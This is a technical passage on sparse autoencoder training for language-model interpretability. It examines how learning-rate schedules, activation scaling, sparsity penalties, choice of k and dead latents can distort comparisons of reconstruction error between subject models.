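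Suppose that $1\times10^{-4}$ is the best rate for training 16,384 latents to convergence, and that the best rate falls with width in the same way as the largest usable one. The two findings then imply these values:

| Width | Training to convergence | Fixed compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 32,768 | $0.71\times10^{-4}$ | $2.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| 65,536 | $0.50\times10^{-4}$ | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ |

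Doubling the width lowers the best learning rate by 29%, and quadrupling the width halves it. Training length matters more, since the width would have to grow sixteenfold to change the best rate by a factor of four.

Using the same learning rate for both autoencoders can put either one at a disadvantage. If the rate is too high for the wider autoencoder, that autoencoder settles at a higher error or fails to converge. If the rate is too low for both, the narrower one is further from its best rate and learns more slowly than it could. Training both on the same number of tokens complicates the choice of rate, because the wider autoencoder ends further from convergence, and shorter runs favor higher rates.

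Like the exponents for training tokens, the width law comes from individual subject models, so it leaves out the effect of dimension. If that effect applied in full, doubling both $d$ and $n$ would mean halving the learning rate instead of reducing it to 71%. Autoencoders do seem to have been harder to train on GPT-4 at high rates. Gao and colleagues had to clip large gradients on GPT-4 to prevent divergence and did not clip them on GPT-2 small, but the GPT-4 runs also included much wider autoencoders, which could explain the difference.

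Studies differ in whether they lower the learning rate as width grows. The autoencoders in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follow the $1/\sqrt{n}$ law. Karvonen and colleagues list a single rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, although the law lowers the limit by a factor of four over that range. Because they used the same widths on both subject models, this mismatch affects their trends with width more than their comparisons between models. Anthropic's interpretability team also held the learning rate fixed when studying how loss falls with width and training steps. In its *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team warns that tuning the rate together with those settings might change the trends.

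### Activations on a different scale

Multiplying every activation of a subject model by a constant $c$ leaves the sparse structure unchanged. A TopK autoencoder that worked before can keep its encoder and decoder matrices and only needs its bias changed from $b_{\text{pre}}$ to $c\,b_{\text{pre}}$. It then outputs exactly $c$ times its old reconstruction, and the FVU is the same.

Training proceeds differently in the two cases. The gradient for the encoder matrix grows by a factor of $c^2$, because the error and the input each grow by a factor of $c$. Adam divides this factor out, so the encoder matrix moves toward the same target at the same pace. The bias also takes steps of about the same size, but its target is $c$ times as far from zero, so it needs about $c$ times as many steps.

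At $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$, moving one entry of the bias from 0 to 1 takes at least about 3,300 updates. Moving it to 10 takes 33,000, and to 100 takes 333,000. A run of 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048 has only about 244,000 updates, too few to reach 100. A run of 10 million tokens would be too short to reach even 10. Until the bias reaches the value it needs, the latents have to represent a constant offset that the bias should supply. A slow bias can also keep latents dead, as a later section explains.

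In theory, then, the learning rate for $b_{\text{pre}}$ should grow in proportion to the length of the activations. Gao and colleagues make this point, but they found that an extremely wide range of learning rates worked in practice, with little effect on quality. This may be partly because they initialize $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of a sample of activations, so it doesn't have to move far. A bias that starts at zero has to move farther, so its learning rate may matter more.

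Very small activations can make the encoder take smaller steps than the nominal learning rate implies. If one model's activations are 100 times smaller than another's, its encoder gradients are 10,000 times smaller, and $\varepsilon$ may no longer be negligible beside $\sqrt{v}$. Gao and colleagues had small gradients because they averaged them over large batches, so they set $\varepsilon$ to $6.25\times10^{-10}$, one sixteenth of the common default, and lowered it further for some of their largest runs.

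### What normalization makes equal

The usual remedy is to rescale the activations before training. Karvonen and colleagues estimate one constant for each set of activations, chosen so that the mean squared length is 1, to help settings transfer between layers and models. After training they fold the constant into the weights, so the finished autoencoder accepts unscaled activations. Because the overall scale is equal during training, a factor like $c$ can no longer slow the training of the bias on one model or make $\varepsilon$ matter.

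A learning rate can be reused only with the same normalization. Anthropic also normalizes by a single constant, but chooses it to give an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, which makes a typical entry about 1. Under Karvonen and colleagues' rule, a typical entry is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B. A bias that starts at zero therefore has to move about 48 times as far under Anthropic's rule. Copying a learning rate from one recipe to the other would change how quickly the biases learn relative to the weights.

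Scaling a model's activations by one constant also leaves their shape unchanged. It multiplies the mean and the spread equally, so outlier severity, the ratio between them, stays the same, as does the share of variance in each direction. In the tests by Delisle and Tan, everything outside the dominant direction held about 0.1% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B and 31% in Gemma-2-9B. If both models' activations were centered and scaled to unit mean squared length, this remaining part, which needs most of the latents, would still be about 17 times smaller on Qwen, with a typical length of 0.03 compared with 0.55 on Gemma.

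Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this kind of imbalance near a network's readout, the linear map that turns its last hidden activations into output scores. If the readout stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, two errors that were equal before the stretch count in the ratio 10,000 to 1 afterward. The researchers trained autoencoders on stretched and unstretched versions of the same information and got different results. In a control on a small set of output labels, longer training shrank the reconstruction gap between the two versions from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so most of the gap came from unfinished training.

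Xiao and Wilson also point out that Adam's updates depend on the coordinate axes, because it rescales each entry separately. If all the activations are rotated, an autoencoder rotated in the same way reconstructs them equally well, but training may not find it as quickly. Two subject models could therefore differ in measured fidelity partly because of how their activations line up with the axes. Xiao and Wilson's controls do not rule out other causes of the differences they saw, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

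Gao and colleagues scale each activation to unit length. This goes further than scaling all activations by a single constant, so no token counts for more because its activation is long. They believe a main effect is to reduce the weight of the first positions in a text. The scaling removes some of the imbalance between models, but it also changes what the autoencoder has to reconstruct.

### What warmup and decay do

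Many recipes change the learning rate during training. Warmup raises it from zero to its peak over the first several hundred or thousand updates. At the start, Adam's averages are based on only a few batches and the latents still point in random directions, so steps at the peak rate could do damage that is slow to repair.

Researchers usually specify warmup as a number of updates, which can be a small or large share of a run. With batches of 2,048 tokens, a warmup of 1,000 updates takes about 2 million tokens. That is 0.4% of Karvonen and colleagues' full runs, but 41% of the training before their first checkpoint, at 5 million tokens.

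Decay lowers the rate toward the end. Under a constant rate, the weights never settle completely, because random differences between batches keep pushing them around. A simple case gives the size of the effect. Take one weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, and suppose that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ dominates its gradient. Adam then divides the gradient by about $\sigma$. Ignoring momentum, the weight ends up fluctuating around $\theta^*$ with variance $\eta\sigma/2h$, which adds

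$$\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma}{2h} = \frac{\eta\sigma}{4}$$

to the loss on average. Halving the rate halves this extra loss, and lowering the rate slowly to zero removes it.

A run that stops before its decay phase or uses a constant rate still has the extra loss. If the autoencoder on model A has finished its decay and the one on model B has not, part of the gap is due to the schedule. This can happen when a researcher compares a public autoencoder with a new one, or stops a slow run early on the larger model. Training both autoencoders at the same constant rate does not guarantee that the extra losses cancel, because they depend on each autoencoder's number of weights and gradient noise, so decaying both runs to zero is safer.

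Reporting only the peak learning rate can also hide large differences in how much training a schedule involves. A rate that stays at its peak until the last fifth of a run, then falls linearly to zero, averages 90% of the peak, compared with 50% for one that follows a cosine curve from the peak to zero over the whole run.

### The schedules in use and the value of decay

The table lists several published schedules, including one for synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and the Anthropic team's default from *Circuits Updates* (2025).

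| Recipe | Peak rate | Warmup | Later schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | set by width | none in most runs | constant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $5\times10^{-5}$ by default | none listed | linear to zero over the last 20% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2\times10^{-4}$ by default | none listed | linear to zero over the last 20% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 1,000 updates | to zero over the last 20% |
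| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | $3\times10^{-4}$ | none listed | linear to zero over the last third |
| Braun and colleagues | $5\times10^{-4}$ | yes | cosine to 10% of the peak |

Anthropic's default learning rate rose fourfold in nine months, while the team also moved from ReLU to JumpReLU autoencoders and from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 to batches of 32,768. Braun and colleagues chose their rate partly for stability. At higher rates, L0 could fall at first and then rise slowly during training, so the stopping point would affect both sparsity and fidelity. Changing the rate also changed how many latents stayed alive. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of vision models, swept the learning rate separately for each setting.

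Both of Anthropic's updates recommend learning rate decay, but neither gives a figure for how much it improves FVU, and both say that the team had not tested every choice separately. The 2024 update says the team was generally excited by any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. For an FVU of 0.215, a 1% improvement would be about 0.002. That is negligible compared with most gaps between models, but close to the 0.003 gap between Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B after Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately.

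Gao and colleagues tested several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the number of tokens needed to converge, but this doesn't show whether decay lowers the final error. Decay also has less fluctuation to remove in their setup. Their batches are 64 times as large as Karvonen and colleagues', which should make the gradient noise about eight times smaller, and they evaluate a moving average of recent weights, which smooths out some of the remaining fluctuation. Their finding may not hold for smaller batches without averaging. They also noticed, anecdotally, that lowering the learning rate of an autoencoder trained for a fixed compute budget reduced its number of dead latents.

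The Pythia-70M autoencoders mentioned earlier give a rough indication of the effect of decay. Li used 1,000 updates of warmup and then a constant rate, whereas the library that EleutherAI used decays the rate. The two sets had similar FVU values, but other differences between them could hide a benefit from decay. A cleaner test would be to finish each subject model's autoencoder run twice from the same checkpoint, saved just before the decay phase, once with decay and once at a constant rate.

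### Muon and Signum

Some researchers have replaced Adam with Muon, which adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. In principle, this should help when a few directions dominate the gradients. Muon's update also rotates with the activations, so it avoids Adam's dependence on the axes. Signum, a simpler optimizer, keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$.

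The evidence on autoencoders is mostly informal. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) mentions that Muon converged up to five times as fast as Adam on activations from Qwen3.5-0.8B, but this was not a controlled comparison, and the autoencoders differ in design from the standard one. Some practitioners who train standard autoencoders report that Muon and Signum cut training time by about half and revive dead latents.

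The evidence is firmer for other networks. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, on two language models and two vision models, using matched starting weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. When compared by training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of its training time. Muon was also more sensitive to poor settings. A randomly chosen configuration had an expected shortfall from the best result of 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. If autoencoders behave similarly, switching to Muon could shrink the gaps caused by short training but widen those caused by using one untuned learning rate for different models.

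## Sparsity penalties and unequal numbers of active latents

Autoencoders reconstruct better when more of their latents are active. So if the autoencoders for two subject models have different L0, the one with more active latents has an advantage, whatever the subject models are like. Training both autoencoders with the same L1 penalty coefficient $\lambda$ can easily create this difference.

### The same coefficient on larger activations

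Suppose one model's activations are exactly $c$ times as large as another's and otherwise identical. If the decoder directions have length 1, the latents must also be $c$ times as large, and the loss becomes

$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|z\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right).$$

Training on the larger activations with $\lambda$ is thus equivalent to training on the smaller ones with $\lambda/c$. The larger activations get a weaker penalty, so more latents stay active and the error is lower. The fixed length of the directions matters because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

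The earlier one-latent example of shrinkage extends to any correct value $a$ and any $\lambda$. The best output is then

$$f = \max\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every active latent and switches off any latent whose correct value is $\lambda/2$ or less. For example, a token might contain five concepts at right angles to each other, with strengths 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The table shows the result for these strengths and for strengths four times as large.

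| Scale | $\lambda$ | Latent values | Active latents | Squared error as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 28, 12, 4, 0, 0 | 3 | 5.0% |

With $\lambda=2$ at both scales, the larger activations look more than ten times easier to reconstruct, although the structure is the same. Multiplying $\lambda$ by four for the larger activations removes the difference. A fourfold difference in scale is realistic. In the Pythia runs described earlier, the 410M model's activations had about 18 times the variance of the 70M model's, which makes them about 4.2 times as large.

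In the first row, shrinkage accounts for 3 of the total squared error of 4.25, because each of the three active latents is 1 too low. With the correct values, the same three latents would leave an error of 1.5% of the squared length. Shrinkage lowers each active latent by the same amount, so it removes an eighth of the strongest and half of the weakest. The reductions would be less uniform in a real autoencoder, where directions overlap.

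Penalties that count active latents depend even more on scale. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss regardless of its value, multiplying the activations by $c$ divides the effective coefficient by $c^2$. The JumpReLU penalty in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) is close to such a count. For directions of length 1, it is $\lambda\sum_i\tanh(4z_i)$, so a latent with a value of 1 adds almost $\lambda$, and larger values add hardly any more.

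Normalizing the activations removes the factor $c$, but the same $\lambda$ can still give different L0. Suppose two models' activations both have a squared length of 100. A token in model A combines four concepts of strength 5, while a token in model B combines one of strength 9 and nineteen of strength 1. With $\lambda=1$, four latents are active on A and twenty on B. With $\lambda=2$, the penalty switches off the nineteen weak latents, leaving four active on A and one on B, so B no longer has more active latents than A.

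### Matching autoencoders on L0

One remedy is to train several autoencoders on each model with different values of $\lambda$, plot error against L0, and compare the models at a common L0. The runs seldom have exactly the chosen L0, so the experimenter has to interpolate. Gao and colleagues used straight lines between points on logarithmic axes. If one run has an error of 0.30 at an L0 of 50 and another has 0.20 at 200, this method gives 0.245 at an L0 of 100, while a straight line on ordinary axes would give 0.267. That difference could matter when the gap between models is small, so it helps to have runs close to the target L0. The two models' curves may also cross, in which case the model that looks easier to reconstruct depends on the chosen L0.

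Autoencoders matched on L0 can still differ in shrinkage. In the simple case above, shrinkage adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error for each active latent. If one model needs twice the $\lambda$ to reach the same L0 on activations of the same scale, its shrinkage error is four times as large. Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 128, error fell more slowly with width for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK autoencoders. A comparison using an L1 penalty may therefore understate how well a wider autoencoder could reconstruct a larger model's activations.

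The average can also hide large differences between tokens. If 99% of tokens activate 32 latents and 1% activate 3,200, L0 is about 64. An autoencoder that activates 64 latents on every token has almost the same L0 but uses twice as many latents to reconstruct a typical token.

Training with a sparsity penalty often includes a warmup that raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero, so L0 starts high and falls. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised $\lambda$ over 100 million tokens for their JumpReLU autoencoders, in runs of up to a billion tokens, so that the penalty would stay constant for most of training. If the increase is linear, a checkpoint at 10 million tokens has a tenth of the final penalty. Its L0 would be high, and it could appear to reconstruct better than a finished autoencoder on another model.

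Two autoencoders with the same final L0 can also learn different latents depending on whether L0 fell or rose to that value during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data whose correct L0 was 11. They changed L0 gradually over the first 25,000 updates, then held it at 11 for 5,000 more. The autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 learned the correct latents, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

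TopK autoencoders avoid both the search for $\lambda$ and the shrinkage from the L1 penalty. But L0 can be lower than $k$ if the autoencoder also applies a ReLU, which zeroes any negative pre-activations among the $k$ largest. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest were almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the $k$th largest often becomes negative as $k$ grows. Measuring L0 on each model is therefore safer than assuming that it equals $k$.

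### How large a gap unequal L0 can create

The formula for GPT-4 by Gao and colleagues, used earlier to compare widths, also gives an idea of the effect of $k$. At a width of 131,072, it becomes approximately

$$L(k) = 0.496\,k^{-0.235} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The predicted error is 0.42 for $k=32$ and 0.37 for $k=64$. Two autoencoders of the same width, trained on the same model, would thus differ in error by about 0.044 because one had twice as many active latents. Getting the same improvement at $k=32$ would require an autoencoder about four times as wide. Even a 10% difference in L0 changes the error by about 0.006 near $k=32$.

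The formula's coefficients would be different for other subject models. The formula also holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations. Smaller models reach that range at a lower $k$. For example, $k = 256$ is half the activation dimension of Pythia-70M but only 3% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

### A comparison of three ready-made autoencoders

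Unequal sparsity affected a comparison by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*. They downloaded one autoencoder each for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, mainly to study how autoencoders arrange related concepts. In an appendix, they observe that reconstruction was better on the larger models and attribute this to the conflict between sparsity and reconstruction, because a larger share of latents was active on those models.

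The table gives their settings and the mean squared errors for prompts about months, at the smallest intervention tested. The implied number of active latents is the reported share multiplied by the width.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 512 | 768 | 2,304 |
| Layer, counting from 0 | 5 of 0–5 | 11 of 0–11 | 19 of 0–25 |
| Width | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
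| Reported share of latents active | 0.00026% | 0.0039% | 0.03% |
| Implied active latents per token | 0.09 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Mean squared error | 471 | 58 | 44 |

If the reported shares are right, the Pythia autoencoder had no active latents on at least nine tokens out of ten. It would have output the same constant for all those tokens, so its high error would be expected.

The figure for GPT-2 is doubtful, however. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that autoencoders from the same GPT-2 release use TopK with $k=32$ and have 32,768 latents. The active share would then be 0.098%, about 25 times what Sun and colleagues report. They may have calculated the share differently from how they describe, or the autoencoder may have behaved unusually on their prompts. If about 32 latents were active on GPT-2 and 20 on Gemma, a larger number of active latents could not explain Gemma's lower error.

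The errors are a poor basis for ranking the models. They are raw squared errors, so they depend on the scale of the activations. Sun and colleagues also calculated them after shifting groups of latents to study the effect of separating the groups, so they don't measure how well the unmodified autoencoders reconstruct ordinary text. For the months prompts, a larger shift reduced the Pythia error from 471 to 248. The autoencoders are also for different layers, the last one for Pythia and GPT-2 and one about three quarters of the way through the model for Gemma.

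Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for regularization, or how each autoencoder was made sparse. Doing so would require training autoencoders at a common L0 on comparable layers and evaluating them with a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

### When the shared L0 is wrong for one model

Even the same L0 may suit one subject model better than the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each set of activations has a correct L0, or at least a narrow range of correct values, and that autoencoders with a different L0 learn the wrong latents.

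They tested this on synthetic activations built from known concepts. In a small example, five concepts had directions at right angles to each other, and each was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first concept tended to appear together with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another autoencoder from these correct directions but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent while the others were active, those latents picked up a negative component of its direction.

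The mixing happens because it lowers the error. If two concepts often appear together and the autoencoder can use only one latent, a direction that includes some of both reconstructs the activation better on average than a direction for one of them. In a larger example with 50 concepts and a correct L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between them by fidelity would therefore reject the correct one. Setting L0 too low affected every latent. Setting it too high also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct.

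The correct concepts in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an indirect measure. They project activations onto all the decoder directions and measure the size of the projections for latents that should be inactive. If those latents have clean directions, the projections should be near zero. On the synthetic data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. For both models, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, also worked best at an L0 near 200. Most of the public autoencoders they looked up have an L0 below 100.

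The value of 200 is less certain than the synthetic result. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the measure was nearly flat above 200 and reached its minimum somewhere in that range. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may not be one correct value for all of them. The synthetic experiments also assume that every concept is a single direction, which may not be true in language models.

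If the argument is right, one model can have a higher reconstruction error than another at equal L0 because it needs more latents per token. Suppose typical activations combine 100 concepts in model A and 200 in model B. An L0 of 100 is correct for A but forces B's autoencoder to mix concepts, so B will probably have the higher error. This gap doesn't show that B's activations would still be harder to describe if its autoencoder could use enough latents per token. The gap may even understate how much worse B's latents are, because mixing concepts lowers the error.

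### Lower error with less reliable latents

Increasing $k$ until the error stops falling would not solve this, since error normally keeps falling as $k$ grows. Huang and colleagues found that the latents can also become less reliable as $k$ grows. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128), with three seeds each. They then measured each autoencoder's sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it.

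For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.591 at $k=64$ and 0.497 at $k=128$. At the largest width, squared error improved from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of $k$. Width had little effect on average sensitivity, which was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding at the cutoff between selected and rejected latents. At $k=128$, the last selected latent and the first rejected one had nearly equal pre-activations on 54% of the evaluation texts, up from 10% at $k=32$. A slight change in wording can then swap them. The active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

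Changing $k$ also changes which latents count as rare. Quadrupling $k$ makes the average latent active four times as often, so a different group of latents falls in the 0.5–5% range. Quadrupling the width also changes the group, because it makes the average latent active a quarter as often, but it had little effect on sensitivity. If the change in group explained why sensitivity declines as $k$ increases, we would expect sensitivity to change clearly with width too.

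The exact figures warrant caution for other reasons too. The autoencoders were trained on activations of individual tokens, but the paraphrase test used the average activation over each text. Huang and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another for what appear to be the same baseline autoencoders. This difference is nearly as large as the average decline from $k=32$ to $k=128$.

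The results seem to point in the opposite direction from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which favor an L0 of about 200. The two studies use different subject models and judge latents by different criteria, so both could be right. Neither supports choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone. Very small values of $k$ can also leave more latents dead.

### Choosing $k$ for models of different dimension

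Most experimenters who use TopK give every model the same $k$. Delisle and Tan used $k=64$ for all of their models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, which is 12.5% of the activation's dimension on the smallest model and 0.8% on the largest. An equal $k$ makes sense if the question is how much of an activation a fixed number of concepts can explain, and it gives a human reader the same number of latents to examine per token.

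One argument for keeping $k/d$ equal instead is that activations may contain unstructured noise. Gao and colleagues suggest this noise as a possible source of the error that remains however wide the autoencoder is. If the noise is spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, $k$ directions chosen independently of it capture a fraction $k/d$ of it. With $k=64$, that is 12.5% of the noise on Pythia-70M and 0.8% on Llama-3.1-70B, so the smaller model gets a better score for a reason unrelated to concepts. But matching the smaller model's $k/d$ would require 1,024 active latents on the larger model, and there is no obvious reason why a token should involve 16 times as many concepts because its activation has 16 times as many dimensions.

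The third possibility is to equalize the information in the latents. Recording the active latents on one token takes about

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k} + kb$$

bits, where the first term identifies which latents are active and $b$ is the number of bits used for each value. This accounts for the fact that each active latent carries more information in a wider autoencoder, because it is a choice among more possibilities. Gao and colleagues make a related point when they warn against comparing errors across widths, since a wider autoencoder has a looser information bottleneck.

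Delisle and Tan use widths of $4d$, which gives 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-70B. With $k=64$ and 8 bits per value, encoding the active latents takes about 919 bits per token on the smaller model and 1,176 on the larger. Lowering $k$ to about 49 on the larger model would equalize the bits. These figures depend on the assumed precision and leave out the information in the decoder directions.

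| What the two models share | $k$ on Pythia-70M | $k$ on Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 64 | 64 |
| Share of the dimension | 64 | 1,024 |
| Bits per token | 64 | about 49 |

The number of active latents allowed for the larger model can therefore differ by a factor of about 20 between these rules. The choice of rule matters even for Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider autoencoders to reach the same error. They held $k$ at 32 for every model, so the larger models may have needed more active latents per token as well as wider autoencoders.

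Experimenters can avoid the problem by comparing models with the same dimension, as in the comparison of Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B above. If the dimensions differ, they can plot error against L0 so that readers can compare the models at equal $k$ or equal $k/d$. Lieberum and colleagues plot such curves for the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. The 27B model has twice the dimension of the 2B model, so equal $k/d$ would mean comparing the 2B error at an L0 of 50 with the 27B error at an L0 of 100, ideally using autoencoders of equal width. If the 27B error at both 50 and 100 is higher than the 2B error at 50, the 27B model looks harder to reconstruct under either rule.

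## Why the same autoencoder has more dead latents on some models

The comparison of GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 showed that the same training recipe can leave nearly every latent alive on one subject model and most of them dead on another. The second autoencoder has fewer working latents, which alone may lower its fidelity.

### When a latent counts as dead

A latent is dead if it doesn't activate on any token in a stated sample. The size of the sample matters, because a latent for something rare may work well and simply not come up. If a latent activates on a share $p$ of all tokens, the probability that $N$ independent tokens contain no activation is

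$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use the same 10-million-token window as Gao and colleagues. Simon and colleagues use a window of 256,000 during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterward. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which covers 610 autoencoders for six model families, uses about 122,000 tokens for its main count and 12,288 for another test. The table shows each sample's probability of missing a latent that activates on one token in 100,000.

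| Sample | Used by | Chance of counting the latent as dead |
|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, second test | 88% |
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues, after training | 37% |
| 122,000 | *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, main count | 30% |
| 256,000 | Simon and colleagues, during training | 8% |
| 10 million | Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | practically zero |

Some training code counts updates instead of tokens. A window of 1,000 updates covers about 2 million tokens with a batch size of 2,048 tokens, but 131 million with a batch size of 131,072.

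Another choice is to count latents as dead if they rarely activate, rather than only if they never do. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, almost every latent activated at least once on the 122,000 tokens. With a threshold of one activation per 1,000 tokens, the median dead share ranged from near zero for Gated autoencoders to about 80% for some other types. That threshold is strict for wide autoencoders. With 65,536 latents and $k=64$, the average latent activates slightly less than once per 1,000 tokens, so it would count as dead even if it worked properly.

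In practice, dead latents are also hard to distinguish from rarely active ones. On synthetic data with a low L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents they had counted as dead still activated, though far less often than once per window.

### Effective width

An autoencoder's effective width is the number of its latents that are alive. If 70% of 32,768 latents are dead, about 9,800 remain. At $k=32$, the GPT-4 formula from Gao and colleagues gives an error of 0.47 for 32,768 live latents and 0.53 for 9,800. Doubling the width of an autoencoder this size reduces the error by about half that difference.

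The calculation assumes that the surviving latents are as good as those of a fully trained narrower autoencoder. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of dead latents directly on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, using 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. Their standard recipe left 49% of the latents dead, with a normalized squared error of 0.334. A different initialization left about four latents dead and lowered the error to 0.317. The GPT-4 formula predicts a drop of about 0.03 from doubling the effective width. The measured drop was only about half as large, though it came from a different model and activation site.

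An auxiliary loss that revives latents also left almost none dead in these tests, but the error was 0.322. So two autoencoders can have nearly the same effective width and still differ in fidelity, because some live latents contribute more than others.

### How an offset in the activations leaves latents dead

The AlphaFold3 result mentioned earlier comes from a larger study in which Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on language, vision, protein and genome models. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents and $k=64$, and a standard run used about 410 million tokens. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the run with the lowest error. Most of the dead latents were dead before the first update, though the researchers had expected unusual activations to disturb training gradually.

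The explanation starts with a latent's pre-activation. If $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, $\mu$ is the mean activation and the biases start at zero, then

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Suppose one dimension of the activations is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. That dimension shifts a latent with a weight of 0.01 on it by +10 on every token, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 by −10. The signal from the other dimensions depends on the text, but its standard deviation is only about 1, so the first latent is positive on every token and the second on none.

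A latent is dead if its pre-activation never rises above zero, because ReLU then outputs zero on every token. A latent with a modest positive shift gets past the ReLU but can still be dead, because TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations and those may come from latents with larger shifts on every token.

Outlier severity measures how much the shift dominates:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

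where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Encoder rows start as random vectors of length 1. Their shifts have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, and a typical latent's signal has one of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels in the ratio, so $\gamma$ has the same meaning for models of different dimension.

A latent is dead by ReLU if even its largest signal can't overcome a negative shift. On $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C=4.26$. The share of latents with a shift below $-C$ signal standard deviations is

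$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

To rank among the $k$ largest, a latent has to clear a higher threshold. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token, namely those with the largest shifts. The threshold is therefore the shift that only a share $k/n$ of latents exceed. It lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, or 2.42 for $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$. The share of latents that never reach it is

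$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This share includes the latents that never rise above zero. The table gives the results for 8,192 latents.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest | Latents alive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.2% | about 480 |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% | about 130 |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

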